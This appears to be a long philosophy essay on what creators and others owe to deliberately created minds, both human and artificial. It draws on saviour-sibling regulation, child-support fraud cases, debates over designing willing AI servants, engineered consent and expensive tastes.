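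Wasserman thinks the victims of the Risky Policy have a personal complaint, while the last Americans can at most criticise the policymakers for chauvinism, as anyone could. Another difference slightly complicates the comparison, though Wasserman discusses it and doesn't accept it as the explanation. The Chauvinist policymakers at least gave humanity an extra generation, whereas the Risky policymakers chose the worse of two options.

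If Wasserman is right, a creator's bad purpose gives the created mind an extra complaint. Suppose the profiteer and the lonely resident could each have made minds with easier lives. The resident's minds may have no complaint about having been created, because the resident wanted these particular minds for company. The profiteer's minds do have a complaint against the profiteer, but nothing in Wasserman's argument implies that the neighbours owe them any less.

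A creator can also wrong a mind without a bad motive. Hurley and Weinberg think motive should help determine how much care creators must take, along with whether they could easily have done better. But they also say a person can treat someone as a mere thing by ignoring the foreseeable side effects of pursuing an innocent aim. A lonely resident who never checks whether the new minds will have electricity treats them this way.

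Self-interest also can't be enough to make creation wrong, unless nearly all parents act wrongly. Weinberg (2015), in *The Risk of a Lifetime*, describes procreation as a risk that people impose on children to enrich their own lives by becoming parents, and denies that it is a gift to the child. Some parents also conceive a child partly for other reasons of their own, such as providing a tissue match for a sick sibling. The yacht-buyers seem different because they benefit by giving the child up to someone who will mistreat him, whereas ordinary parents expect to benefit from a relationship in which they look after the child.

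Still, the motive for creating a child is not a good guide to how others should treat the child later. Suppose the yacht-buyers have a change of heart, escape abroad with their son and raise him lovingly. Now suppose another couple conceive a son out of love, but sell him to the same master when they run short of money. The first boy may deserve an apology for how his life began. The second has a much more serious complaint, although his parents had good motives for having him. Both boys have the same claim to food, schooling and freedom.

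Financial compensation for a wrongful creation is harder to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Andrew Cohen asking how anyone can claim compensation for a wrong without which they would not exist. The profiteer's minds can ask for their fees back without answering this, because the profiteer took the fees after the minds already existed.

### Why creators may owe more than strangers do

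If a creator chose to bring a being with needs into existence, perhaps the creator owes something to that being, rather than the other way around. Kant argued in 1797, in *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, that parents bring a person into the world by their own free choice and without that person's consent, and are therefore obliged to make the child content with this situation as far as they can. He held that they may not destroy the child as if it were their property or leave it to chance, and that the child has a right to their care from the start, without any further legal act.

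Kant also holds that once children can support themselves, their parents can't demand repayment for raising them and can appeal only to gratitude. He applies this even to the children of slaves, who he thinks are born free and owe no one the cost of their education. He thinks a slave has a duty to educate his children, but if slavery makes him unable to, the duty passes to his owner. The obligation can therefore fall on someone who had no part in creating the child.

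Puls (2016), in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties*, interprets the duty to make the child happy as an attempt to compensate for the parents' guilt at having brought someone into existence. On this reading, Kant's reasoning supports anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong, though Kant avoids that conclusion by appealing to purposes in nature. But people can accept the duty without feeling guilty about creating a good life. They need only accept that they are responsible for the needs their choice created.

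Schwitzgebel and Garza apply a similar idea to artificial minds, comparing a creator's duties to those of an employer, a parent and a god. They think an employer's duties are usually too weak. A parent's duties fit best when the mind couldn't survive without its creator's support and the creator helps shape its character, but they fit less well if the mind has mature judgment from the start. If the mind lives in a simulation that its creator controls, the creator's duties may be more like a god's.

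A creator might be able to set a mind's default level of happiness, which no human parent can do. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that creators must choose features that won't doom a mind to pointless misery, and must support it or at least give it a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They think people who buy and launch a mind, or adopt one from a previous caretaker, take on similar obligations.

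Philosophers disagree about whether causing someone to exist is enough to create duties to them, and about how demanding those duties are. Peter Vallentyne thinks creators owe their offspring very little. Desyllas defends a causal account of parental duties, on which people are responsible for the foreseeable results of their actions. On this account, parents have put a helpless person in danger, so they must get that person out of it. Desyllas borrows a comparison with someone who accidentally starts a fire in a building and then has a duty to help the people inside.

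Williamson Evers and Murray Rothbard objected that if creation itself produced obligations, parents would have to support their children forever. Desyllas answers that the duty lasts until the child can live independently. That works for most human children, but a software mind might never earn enough to pay for its own electricity. Schwitzgebel and Garza's robot needs $120 a year, so at 5% interest its creator would have to set aside $2,400 to maintain it indefinitely, more than twice what it cost to build.

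Another objection is that the people in the burning building were safe before the fire, whereas a child was never safe before its parents put it in danger. Block and others say that helplessness comes with existing as a human. Desyllas replies that there was no child in danger until the parents created one, and that the child neither caused this nor agreed to it. The child still was never safer than it is now, so the comparison with the fire remains imperfect. But the duty may not depend on having made anyone worse off. Someone who deliberately creates a person with needs has less excuse than a stranger for ignoring those needs.

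A causal account also needs a rule for which causes count. A chip manufacturer, a programmer, an investor and a data centre might all help create a mind. Desyllas draws the line for human parents at making sperm or eggs available for fertilisation, and accepts that this rules out donating them. Cholbi, in *How Procreation Generates Parental Rights and Obligations*, instead treats procreating as a type of action and "not merely a causal relation." That makes it easier to exclude the chip manufacturer, which helped create the mind but didn't decide to create it.

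Voluntarists think parental duties arise only when someone accepts the role of parent. On a strict version of this view, the profiteer could avoid any special duties by announcing that they didn't accept the role. Joseph Millum's version makes this harder, because social convention determines which acts count as accepting the role, and a society could decide that deliberately making a mind is one of them. Desyllas objects that this makes the duty an agreement with society instead of something parents owe directly to the child.

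The two approaches disagree most about accidents. The technician who created Ash by leaving a test running never accepted any role, and on a causal account may have special duties only if the result was foreseeable. The resident who made Birch can't claim ignorance, because the plan to collect fees on what other people would give Birch relied on Birch having needs that somebody would have to meet.

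## Children conceived for a purpose

Some parents have had children for a specific purpose, and regulators and courts have had to decide what difference that makes. The best-documented cases involve "saviour siblings", children conceived to donate tissue to a brother or sister with a serious illness, usually a blood disorder.

A transplant of blood-forming stem cells can cure many of these disorders, but it works best if the donor has the same HLA type (a set of inherited immune markers) as the patient. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Are Saviour Siblings a Special Case in Procreative Ethics?*, put the chance that an unrelated person in the United States is an acceptable match at about 0.25%, against 25% for a sibling. Parents whose other children don't match can try to have one who does:

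1. A clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for a few days.
2. It removes a few cells from each embryo and tests their HLA type. If the sick child's illness is hereditary, it tests for that as well.
3. It transfers a healthy, matching embryo to the mother's womb.
4. After the birth, staff collect blood from the umbilical cord, and doctors transplant its stem cells into the sick child.

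Collecting the blood doesn't hurt the baby, because it comes from the placenta after delivery. If the transplant fails, doctors may later want bone marrow from the child, and collecting that is more invasive.

Besser and Patterson (2026), in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for HLA Matching*, calculate that when both parents carry the gene for a recessive disease and the mother is under 35, only about 9% of embryos are a tissue match, do not have the disease and have normal chromosomes. About half of those would lead to a live birth. Besser and Patterson also cite a European study in which 364 couples went through 704 treatment cycles and 113 couples had a baby.

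The first child selected in this way was Adam Nash, born in the United States in August 2000. His sister Molly had Fanconi anaemia, which damages the bone marrow and reduces the supply of blood cells. *Born to donate* reports that a stem cell transplant was the only known cure, and that the Nashes tried for a matching child on their doctor's advice. Molly received Adam's cord blood that autumn.

### Two British families

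In Britain, clinics needed permission from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). *Selecting Saviour Siblings* (Sheldon and Wilkinson, 2004) describes the two applications that forced the HFEA to take a position.

Raj and Shahana Hashmi's son Zain had beta thalassaemia, a hereditary blood disorder. Any further child of theirs had a one in four chance of inheriting it. They had already conceived another son naturally, hoping his tissue would match Zain's. He was healthy but not a match. In December 2001 the HFEA agreed to let their clinic test embryos for both the disease and the tissue type. Its conditions included that the embryos themselves be at risk of the disease and that the parents intend to use only cord blood.

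Michelle and Jayson Whitaker's son Charlie had a non-hereditary form of Diamond Blackfan anaemia, so a new baby's risk was no higher than anyone else's, about five to seven in a million. The HFEA turned down their request to test embryos. It reasoned that testing would benefit only Charlie, whereas in the Hashmis' case it would also benefit the new child. It also worried that the child might one day suffer from knowing that the parents had chosen one embryo and discarded others mainly to save Charlie. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago instead, and their son Jamie, a perfect match, was born in June 2003.

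The HFEA's distinction is weak. Testing finds an embryo that never had thalassaemia and would have been just as healthy without the test. If the test benefits the embryo at all, it does so by getting it chosen, and Jamie benefited from being chosen as much as a Hashmi child would have. A Hashmi child could also be upset to learn about the discarded embryos. The HFEA's ethics committee had advised against requiring that the embryo be at risk, and in July 2004 the HFEA dropped the requirement. Baldwin (2004), in *New Guidance on Preimplantation Tissue Typing*, told clinics that they could now also select an embryo intending to use the child's bone marrow, though the HFEA would still consider each application separately.

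Meanwhile, the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics had challenged the Hashmi decision in court. The law allowed the HFEA to license treatment that helped women to carry children, and the High Court held that tissue typing did not do this. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2003, because Mrs Hashmi wanted another pregnancy only if she knew that the child could help Zain. The House of Lords upheld that result in 2005. Thorp (2009), in *Saviour Siblings and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Acts 1990 and 2008*, thought the episode showed that the original law was outdated and the decisions under it illogical.

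Parliament amended the law in 2008, and the amended version still applies. A clinic with permission may look for an embryo that matches a sibling with a serious medical condition if the child's cord blood, bone marrow or other tissue could treat the condition. Nobody may select an embryo to provide a kidney or part of a liver.

The United States has no comparable licensing system. According to Besser and Patterson, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in 2023 that clinicians may offer the testing, but advises against using it for illnesses that doctors don't normally treat with a transplant. The European professional society accepts testing only after a family has exhausted the alternatives, and opposes it when nobody is ill. Besser and Patterson describe one such case, in which a woman whose partner had died of leukaemia used his stored sperm to have a daughter who matched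 their healthy son but may never have to donate anything.

### Using a child merely as a means

Human Genetics Alert responded to Jamie Whitaker's birth with *Why it is wrong to select embryos to be tissue donors*. The group objects that selection turns the child into a tool, which breaks Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. The objection doesn't depend on embryos having a right to life, so people who accept abortion and embryo research can share it.

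The usual reply is that using someone as a means is wrong only if they are treated merely as a means. A bus passenger uses the driver to get to work, and that's fine as long as the passenger also treats the driver as a person. Sheldon and Wilkinson, following the ethicists Boyle and Savulescu, argue that parents can likewise want a child for its tissue and love it for its own sake. They add that people also have babies to give an older child a playmate or to save a marriage, and that these reasons are just as instrumental.

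Althorpe and Finneron-Burns doubt that anyone could have a child purely for the child's own sake, since before conception there is no particular child to do it for. They also cite the philosopher Claudia Mills's argument that people like being valued for some reasons that are selfish on the other person's part. A guest who asks why a friend invited her to dinner would rather hear "you tell the best jokes" than "I invited you for your own sake." Adoptive parents can reasonably tell a child that they wanted to rescue it and also knew it would bring them joy.

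Some selfish reasons for becoming a parent, such as adopting a child to get a live-in housekeeper, are unacceptable, as Althorpe and Finneron-Burns agree. Mills thinks conceiving a saviour sibling is also unacceptable, but Althorpe and Finneron-Burns disagree. One way to tell whether a reason is acceptable is to see whether the parents still want the child when it can't do the job.

A Brussels clinic provides a little evidence on this. According to *HLA-matched embryos selected for siblings requiring haematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2005), it treated couples on the understanding that getting a donor was not their only motive. Between 2008 and 2010, an ethicist-psychologist there interviewed 28 couples before treatment. Ten said they wanted another child regardless of the illness, ten had always wanted more children but had waited so they could look after the sick child, and eight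 had considered their families complete until they learned that a new baby might help.

The interviewer also asked what they would do if they were pregnant and a test showed the baby was healthy but not a match. Twenty-two couples said they would keep the pregnancy, while six thought they would end it and try again, partly because their sick child was running out of time. The couples had an obvious reason to give answers the clinic would like, so what parents actually do is better evidence, though there is less of it. Besser and Patterson report that five of the 12 patients who had used the testing at their New York clinic since 2002 later had non-matching embryos transferred to the womb.

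Althorpe and Finneron-Burns also criticise how Sheldon and Wilkinson set up the debate. Sheldon and Wilkinson say that since sick children would die under a ban, its supporters must show that the alternative is even worse. A Kantian who thinks it wrong to use someone merely as a means won't accept that the wrong disappears whenever enough lives are at stake. This criticism is fair, and it means the case against a ban depends mostly on the answer about love.

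Even if the Kantian objection succeeds, it gives no reason to discount the child's claims. As with cloning, someone can condemn the method without thinking that the child matters less. The Kantian objection itself assumes that the child deserves better than to be used as a tool.

### What researchers know about the children

Opponents also predict that saviour siblings will grow up feeling unwanted. Sheldon and Wilkinson reply that a child who saved her brother may be proud of it, and will have his company. They compare her with a child born into a bereaved family who later learns that she was a disappointment because her tissue didn't match. Both accounts are plausible, and Sheldon and Wilkinson admit they can't settle the matter without evidence.

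The medical evidence is fairly good. *Preimplantation genetic testing with HLA matching* (2020) covers 162 couples treated in Brussels between 1998 and 2017. They had 74 babies, 60 of them matches, and the data on the matching newborns were reassuring. Of 26 transplants, 25 succeeded. *Successful haematopoietic stem cell transplantation in 44 children* reports that 44 children recovered fully after transplants from siblings conceived as matches, but it includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often transplants fail. In the European study that Besser and Patterson cite, 77% of the 57 reported transplants were free of complications.

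Researchers studying later development have mostly looked at children born after embryo testing for any reason. One study compared 49 such children with 66 naturally conceived ones at about 18 months. It found almost identical scores on a developmental test (102.7 and 103.3) and no extra stress between parents and children. Twelve of the 49 had weighed less than 2.5 kg at birth, compared with one of the 66. In a separate survey, 47 parents reported that their children, aged 4 to 18, felt neutral or positive about the testing. Neither result is much evidence of how it feels to have been conceived as a donor.

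Studies of children who donated to a sibling, whatever the reason for their conception, have had mixed results. Chan and Tipoe, in *The policy statement of the American academy of pediatrics*, report that in one study about a third of sibling donors thought that doctors and relatives had limited their chance to say no. In another, donors had more anxiety and lower self-esteem than siblings who hadn't donated. Other research found benefits, including closer families and greater sensitivity to other people's needs. According to Medical Xpress (2019), a researcher interviewed 14 health professionals, mostly doctors, who had been involved in donations by children, and the doctors acknowledged that they didn't know the long-term psychological effects.

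Parents are unreliable judges of whether they would mistreat a child they went to such lengths to have, though they are confident that they never would. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns draw partly on *Factors Influencing the Decision-Making Process and Long-Term Interpersonal Outcomes for Parents* (Haude, McCarthy Veach and colleagues, 2016), an interview study of families affected by Fanconi anaemia.

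No study has followed a sizeable group of saviour siblings into adulthood and asked them directly about being conceived to help a sibling. The oldest are now in their mid-twenties, so such a study is possible, but for now the evidence is anecdotal. inviTRA's *What Are Savior Siblings & How Are They Created?* repeats a newspaper quotation from Jamie Whitaker, who knows he was born to help his brother Charlie and says, "It makes me feel closer to Charlie." He is only one person, and his view may be more positive because Charlie's treatment succeeded.

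### Refusing to donate

Besser and Patterson mention Jodi Picoult's novel *My Sister's Keeper*, in which 13-year-old Anna, conceived as a match for her sister Kate, goes to court when her parents insist that she give Kate a kidney. If Anna's origin reduced what she could claim, her parents might have a case, since she would not exist if Kate had been well.

Supporters and opponents of conceiving a saviour sibling, a child who can donate tissue to a sick brother or sister, both reject the idea that the child's moral claims depend on why it was conceived. Opponents fear that the child will be pressured to donate, a fear that makes sense only if the child is entitled to refuse. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns defend the practice partly on the grounds that the ordinary rules for donors apply to every child and "are not trumped by a saviour sibling's reason for genesis". Those rules require a living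 organ donor to give informed consent, and many legal systems also set a minimum age, usually 16.

Younger children can't give valid consent to donating bone marrow, and the procedure does nothing for their own health, so doctors need some other justification for it. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for American children's doctors, sets five conditions:

- No suitable adult donor is available.
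- The donor and the recipient have a strong, positive relationship.
- The transplant has some chance of helping the recipient.
- Doctors have minimised the risks to the donor, and the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to both children.
- The parents agree, and so does the donor where appropriate.

None of these conditions is about why the donor was born. The relationship matters because courts have justified donation by the donor's interest in keeping a brother or sister. In *Curran v. Bosze*, a father in Illinois wanted his young twins tested as possible marrow donors for their half-brother, who had leukaemia and whom they hardly knew. Their mother refused, and in 1990 the state's supreme court ruled in her favour. Chan and Tipoe quote Justice Calvo's explanation that the psychological benefit of donating depends on the children knowing each other in a family. Jamie Whitaker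 would meet this requirement more easily than the twins, but only because he grew up with Charlie.

A saviour sibling may still find it harder to say no. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns compare her to a child whose parents had her partly to share their love of music, and who grows up surrounded by it. That child will feel some pull towards becoming a musician, but nobody thinks this violates her autonomy. The comparison understates the pressure on a saviour sibling, since the other child can give up music without anyone dying. The authors' better argument is that terrible alternatives don't by themselves make a choice involuntary. A crash victim can validly consent to an amputation even if the alternative is death.

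The parents' conflict of interest is a bigger problem. They have to decide whether one child should donate while hoping to save another, and they may have conceived the donor for this purpose. This is a reason for someone outside the family to check the decision. The same reason would apply equally if the parents had the donor for love and discovered only later that the child was a match.

### When one parent deceives the other

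Saviour siblings take little or nothing from people outside the family. Child support is a closer parallel to strategic creation, because a parent who deceives a partner to conceive can then rely on the partner's duty to pay.

Judge Wachtler (1983) wrote the leading New York decision, *L. Pamela P. v. Frank S*. The case began in Family Court, which found that the mother wanted to have this man's child regardless of his wishes and had deliberately misled him about using contraception. She denied that they had discussed it. The Family Court judge reasoned, in an opinion that Counsel Stack reproduces, that her planned deceit barred her from benefiting financially at his expense. Parents normally shared the cost of supporting a child according to their means, but under this reasoning the father would have to pay only what the mother couldn't.

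This arrangement was meant to leave the child no worse off. The child needed $945 a month, and the only issue was which parent should provide it. The court found that the mother couldn't contribute much without neglecting her own needs, so it ordered the father to pay $790 anyway.

The New York Appellate Division rejected the fraud defence in *Pamela P. v. Frank S.* (1982) and raised the award to the full $945, backdated to June 1980. New York's highest court agreed the following year. Wachtler explained that the law required judges to consider the child's needs and the parents' means, and didn't let them consider whose fault the conception was. The father also argued that the state was violating his constitutional right to decide whether to have children. Wachtler replied that this right protected him from government interference, and that the mother had not stopped him from using contraception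 himself.

In another New York case, a father asked the court to excuse him from child support and to refuse to declare him the father. Judge Schwartz compared this to asking for the rescission of a contract, which puts both sides back where they were before they signed it. A court can't undo a child's birth the way it can order the return of a car, and excusing the father would leave the child short of money and without a legal father.

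This is expensive for the deceived man. The two awards differed by $155 a month, or $1,860 a year. But without the deception he might have had no child to support, and $945 a month for 21 years comes to about $238,000. Wachtler acknowledged that the mother may have treated him unfairly, but said that Family Court was the wrong place to settle disputes between the parents alone. Other courts have also been reluctant to hear such disputes. In 1980, in *Stephen K. v. Roni L.*, a California court refused to let a man sue for damages over a similar lie, because it didn't want to supervise what people promise each other in private.

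To protect the child, the New York courts refused to consider the mother's fault when they divided the cost of support, but they didn't need to go that far. A court could order the father to pay the full amount each month and then let him recover some of it from the mother, as long as this left her enough to look after the child. In this case there was apparently little to recover.

### Where the comparison with parents weakens

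The Nashes wanted something from Adam's own body, and they would have gained just as much if nobody outside the family had owed him anything. In the fund example, the profiteer gains only because the neighbours honour the new minds' claims. Refusing to pay out of the fund would therefore stop the profiteer, but refusing to support children like Adam would do little to discourage parents like the Nashes. We can't learn from saviour siblings whether withholding support as a deterrent is ever justified, because nobody has had a reason to try it on them.

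Parental love is another difference. The defence against the Kantian objection relies on parents who want the child as well as the tissue and who will look after the child for years after the transplant. A profiteer who makes 100 minds for the fees may have no other interest in them, so someone could approve of saviour siblings and still condemn the profiteer. But Jamie Whitaker's right to refuse to give Charlie a kidney doesn't depend on his parents' love. He would still have that right if they were indifferent to him, and he would probably need it more.

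Matched births are also rare. Besser and Patterson report that the laboratory behind the first one had helped produce 569 matched babies by 2023, after more than two decades of work. These cases therefore can't show how well a rule that fully protects every child would hold up if created minds were easy to copy.

Child support comes closer because the mother relied on someone else's duty. But she seems to have wanted a child more than the money, and the father took part in the conception, even if he didn't agree to its result. He also told the court he could afford whatever it ordered. The neighbours in the fund example had no part in making the minds, and each new batch leaves them less able to pay. They are more like taxpayers who support a child when neither parent can, and some governments have limited that support, hoping to influence how many children people have.

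## When the creator's purpose is built into what the mind wants

Ash and Birch, the two identical minds on neighbouring machines, differed only in why they existed. But a real creator who writes a mind's program can also choose its desires to suit the purpose it was created for.

In the fund example, the profiteer takes 3 units in fees from each mind's share of 5. If the minds wanted to make their creator rich, the profiteer wouldn't need to charge a fee. Suppose each mind needs 1 unit for electricity and happily gives the profiteer the other 4. The profiteer then receives 400 units instead of 300, and the net gain rises from 95 to 195.

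A different problem arises if another creator makes minds with expensive cravings, so that anyone who wants them to be content has to spend a lot.

### Minds that enjoy serving

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended designing robots that want to serve people, at a time when the few philosophers who had discussed the idea mostly thought it would be a new form of slavery. He developed the argument in a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, which imagines a machine that can make any kind of person at the push of a button. Petersen starts with buttons that few people would object to and works towards the controversial ones:

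1. One button combines a couple's DNA and grows the baby they might have conceived anyway.
2. Another makes a person who dislikes tobacco or takes unusual pleasure in mathematics. Parents already try to produce such people through upbringing.
3. Another makes a person who enjoys nothing more than making others happy.
4. The last makes a person whose great joy is clean, folded laundry.

Natural selection might eventually produce people who love mathematics or helping others as much as we love food. It would be odd to call those people unfree, or to think it wrong to give birth to one. The machine could make an exact duplicate of such a person, and Petersen can't see why the duplicate would be any less free. He thinks the same reasoning applies to the launderer.

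The launderer could also reason its way out of its desire, much as Gandhi could refuse food, and Petersen says it would then be wrong to make it keep working. If it still wants to do laundry and there is none left, he thinks we would have to dirty some clothes for it. So Petersen holds that a planted desire can create obligations like any other desire.

Petersen also considers the objection that a launderer's life is less fulfilling than a sculptor's. He replies that even if it is, someone could press both buttons, making the launderer an extra person with a worthwhile life. If adding such a life were wrong because better ones were possible, humans would have to stop having children as soon as the machine could make people capable of higher pleasures. This is a good reply to the claim that the launderer's life isn't good enough, but it doesn't address objections to how the maker treats the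 launderer. Petersen admits that the whole business still sometimes strikes him as "ethically fishy".

Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss a talking cow, invented by Douglas Adams, that recommends parts of its own body to restaurant diners and looks forward to killing itself for them. The cow gets what it wants, but Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that its designers have made it wrongly believe its life matters less than a tasty meal for strangers. They propose that any AI with the same moral status as a human should have a proper sense of its own worth, and time to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

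A mind can have a humble job without failing this test. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, describes Cam, who has cleaned up after students in a university cafeteria since the 1980s. Cam likes the work, reads in the evenings and rides a motorcycle through the desert on weekends. A mind like Cam would respect itself. It would quit if conditions became bad enough, and wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it. A creator who wants reliable servants would have to leave out this independence. Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably approve of a world full of delighted servants, and doesn't expect to persuade one.

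*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) argues that creating willing servants impairs their autonomy. One of its two reasons is that the servants' desires are derivative. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because somebody wants a clean room, and would want something else if that person did. The philosopher Thomas Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Bales compares the servants to her, but she still has some wishes of her own, which they lack.

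This reason has less force against Petersen's launderer, which wants clean laundry whether or not anybody needs a shirt, but Bales's other reason still applies. If the creator gave the launderer its desire to serve the creator's own interests, Bales thinks the launderer's autonomy is impaired, whatever the desire is for. The creator's purpose itself then seems to matter, apart from its effect on the mind. This argument assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relationships, which Bales acknowledges is controversial. Someone who thinks autonomy depends only on how well a person can now reflect on their desires has much less reason to agree.

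Designers might also act badly without harming anyone. In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) notes that critics fault designers for being manipulative, among other things, and he has defended this criticism himself. He still opposes making it a crime to create willing servants, except perhaps extremely servile ones. In one of his examples, a professor who wants an intellectual heir gradually instils a love of philosophy in a student with no career plans, then steers her into graduate school. The professor behaves badly, but imprisoning him would be excessive.

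All these objections criticise the creator. Bales says explicitly that the question is whether to create such servants, which is separate from how to treat them once they exist. If the objections succeed, the creator has wronged the servants, and it would be strange for the neighbours to treat that as a reason to give them less.

### Consent that a designer has arranged

The neighbours might have a better argument. If the minds are glad to give their units away, perhaps nobody has to protect them from the profiteer.

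Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent, if it is capable of giving it. But they warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard, even for an AI as capable as a human adult, because a designer might have engineered it. An employer might also get consent without engineering it. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 different minds to work for nothing but their electricity, and only one accepts. The employer can make 999 copies of that one and have 1,000 consenting workers, although none of the minds that refused has changed its answer. Bostrom and Shulman fear that market demand for compliant minds could produce an enormous exploited underclass in this way.

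They don't think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motivations. They recommend creating minds that will probably approve of having been created, but they don't think approval is enough. People should try not to create a mind that would probably have a wretched life, even if it would be glad to exist.

Consent normally matters because it gives some evidence that an arrangement suits the person, and because it lets people run their own lives. When the profiteer has chosen the minds for their generosity, their consent is weaker evidence. The neighbours would have learned more if the minds had been able to keep their money for a few years and try spending it on themselves. If a mind had done this and still wanted to give the money away, stopping it would be hard to justify. A creator could defeat this test by giving the mind a desire too deep to lose. Bales, following Alfred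 Mele, treats such a desire as one that the creator has compelled the mind to have.

### Minds with expensive desires

Bostrom and Shulman would prefer people to create minds whose combined preferences don't clash strongly with those of the existing population. A strategic creator may gain from ignoring this advice. Suppose each resident gets one point of satisfaction from each unit of resources. A profiteer makes 20 minds that crave a kind of music to which the profiteer owns the rights, and each mind needs 5 units for one point of satisfaction. For comparison, suppose someone else makes 100 frugal minds, which get 5 points from each unit. The residents could give everyone an equal share or aim for equal satisfaction.

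| | Equal shares | Equal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| With the 20 music-lovers | 8.3 units each | 5 units per resident, 25 per mind |
| With the 100 frugal minds | 5 units each | 8.3 units per resident, 1.7 per mind |

If the residents aim for equal satisfaction, the 20 music-lovers receive 500 units, as much as the 100 ordinary minds did, but cost only 40 units to make. A profiteer who keeps 60% of this money gains 255. The residents have a selfish reason to insist that every new mind be frugal. If they wanted the greatest total satisfaction instead, they would have to give everything to the frugal minds.

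Philosophers have discussed the human version of this problem since the 1980s. In *What is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) describes a wealthy man with several children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. If the father wants his children to have equal welfare, he may have to leave extra money to the playboy as well as to the blind child. Dworkin thinks this is a serious objection to equality of welfare, particularly when people have deliberately cultivated their expensive tastes. He prefers equality of resources, in which people get fair shares and are responsible for what they want to do with them. He makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he considers more like handicaps.

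G. A. Cohen replied that Dworkin was wrong about what people should be held responsible for. Cohen thought they should be held responsible for their choices but not for their bad luck. Someone who sets out to acquire a taste for rare wine can pay for it, but someone who couldn't help forming an expensive taste, and can't now get rid of it, has a claim to help. Their claim is much like that of a person who can move normally but only in severe pain, and who needs expensive painkillers. Kaplow (2020), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, notes that expensive tastes also led Richard Arneson to favour equal opportunity for welfare over equal welfare. The music-lovers have a strong case on Arneson's view too, since they never had an opportunity to want something cheaper.

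The profiteer's minds have an especially clear claim to compensation on Cohen's view because, unlike most humans with expensive tastes, they did nothing to encourage theirs. But other people must then give up resources to satisfy whatever cravings a creator chooses to plant. Dworkin's view protects them better. With equal shares, the profiteer gains only about 58 units, the same as from any 20 minds that spent 60% of their shares on their creator. But the music-lovers get only 1.7 points of satisfaction each, compared with 8.3 for the residents.

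It also seems harsh to tell the music-lovers to take responsibility for a craving that someone else chose and that they may be unable to change. Dworkin might treat the craving as a handicap if they wished they didn't have it. But then a creator could earn more by making minds ashamed of their cravings. Minds that were proud of their taste in music would get no extra help, even though the creator would have designed the pride too.

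If 60% of the price of the music is profit, then 3 of every 5 units the residents spend on it go to the creator, and the minds get nothing from that profit. If the residents could buy the music at cost, they could give everyone equal satisfaction with about 14 units for each mind and 7 for each resident. Much of the apparent expense of the minds' taste therefore comes from the creator's markup.

### Does a planted desire count in full?

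So far, satisfaction has stood in for welfare, but theories of welfare disagree about whether getting what one wants is good in itself.

Hedonists think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. On their view, a mind's pleasure in the music counts in full, whoever gave it that taste, and so does the launderer's delight in clean sheets. A hedonist may also be glad that the creator chose to make minds that are easily pleased.

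On a simple desire theory, a mind is better off whenever it gets what it wants, so planted desires count in full too. Many versions leave out some desires. Shulman and Bostrom mention theories that exclude sadistic desires, or unreasonable ones such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require that the person endorse having the desire, or that it come with suitable feelings, such as joy or stress. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably meet these requirements by giving a digital mind the endorsement and the feelings along with the desire. None of the requirements excludes a desire simply because somebody planted it.

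Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better to some extent whatever the person wants. They can say the launderer is missing a lot, even if it never feels deprived. They would give the launderer's desire less weight than a hedonist gives its pleasure, but only because laundry isn't worth much. They would say the same about a human who came to love laundry on their own.

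The theories disagree more sharply about the minds that want their creator to be rich. Suppose one of these minds has no feelings about the matter and never learns whether its wish has come true. If the residents send its creator 5 units on its behalf, a hedonist will say the mind has gained nothing, and most objective-list theorists would probably agree. A simple desire theorist has to say the mind is better off, which seems a good reason to doubt the simple theory. If the doubters are right, satisfying this desire benefits only the creator, and that would be equally true if the mind had acquired the desire through a programming error.

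Desire theories also have trouble measuring how strongly designed minds want things. A standard method assigns numbers to outcomes according to which gambles a mind would accept. Shulman and Bostrom point out that multiplying all these numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes none of the mind's choices. A mind whose numbers are a million times larger therefore behaves exactly like the original. A creator who claims that the music-lovers want their music a million times more than a resident wants dinner needs other evidence, such as the emotions that accompany the desire. Some theorists avoid the problem by giving every mind's preferences equal weight, but then a thermostat, if it has preferences, might count as much as a person.

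### What upbringing and evolution also plant

If the residents proposed a separate rule discounting any desire that someone planted for their own benefit, it would also discount many desires that people and animals have. Breeders gave labradors a love of fetching because it was useful to hunters, but Petersen observes that fetching is now part of what makes a labrador's life go well. Similarly, a couple might raise their son to love farming so that he will take over the family farm. If he loves farming at forty and then loses the farm, he suffers as much as a neighbour who happened to fall in love with farming on a school trip.

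A defender of the rule could reply that a labrador or a farmer's son isn't much like a willing servant. Bales gives several such differences. Labradors have plenty of other desires, and often want to fetch for longer than their owners want to throw. Parents needn't intend their children to be servile, and evolution isn't an agent, so it can't treat anyone with disrespect. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that creating a servant is worse than breeding a labrador, but they don't show that the servant's disappointment is any less bad for the servant.

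Planted desires sometimes deserve less weight. Bales retells Mele's story of Beth, a contented but not very industrious academic whose dean hypnotises her into working as hard as her colleague Ann. If Beth now wants to spend every weekend in the library, her friends have a reason to hesitate before helping her. They know the dean overrode her earlier values, so the best help may be to undo the hypnosis. Chomanski notes that a newly programmed mind had no earlier values to override. Removing the music-lovers' craving wouldn't restore anything they had lost, though they might still welcome the change.

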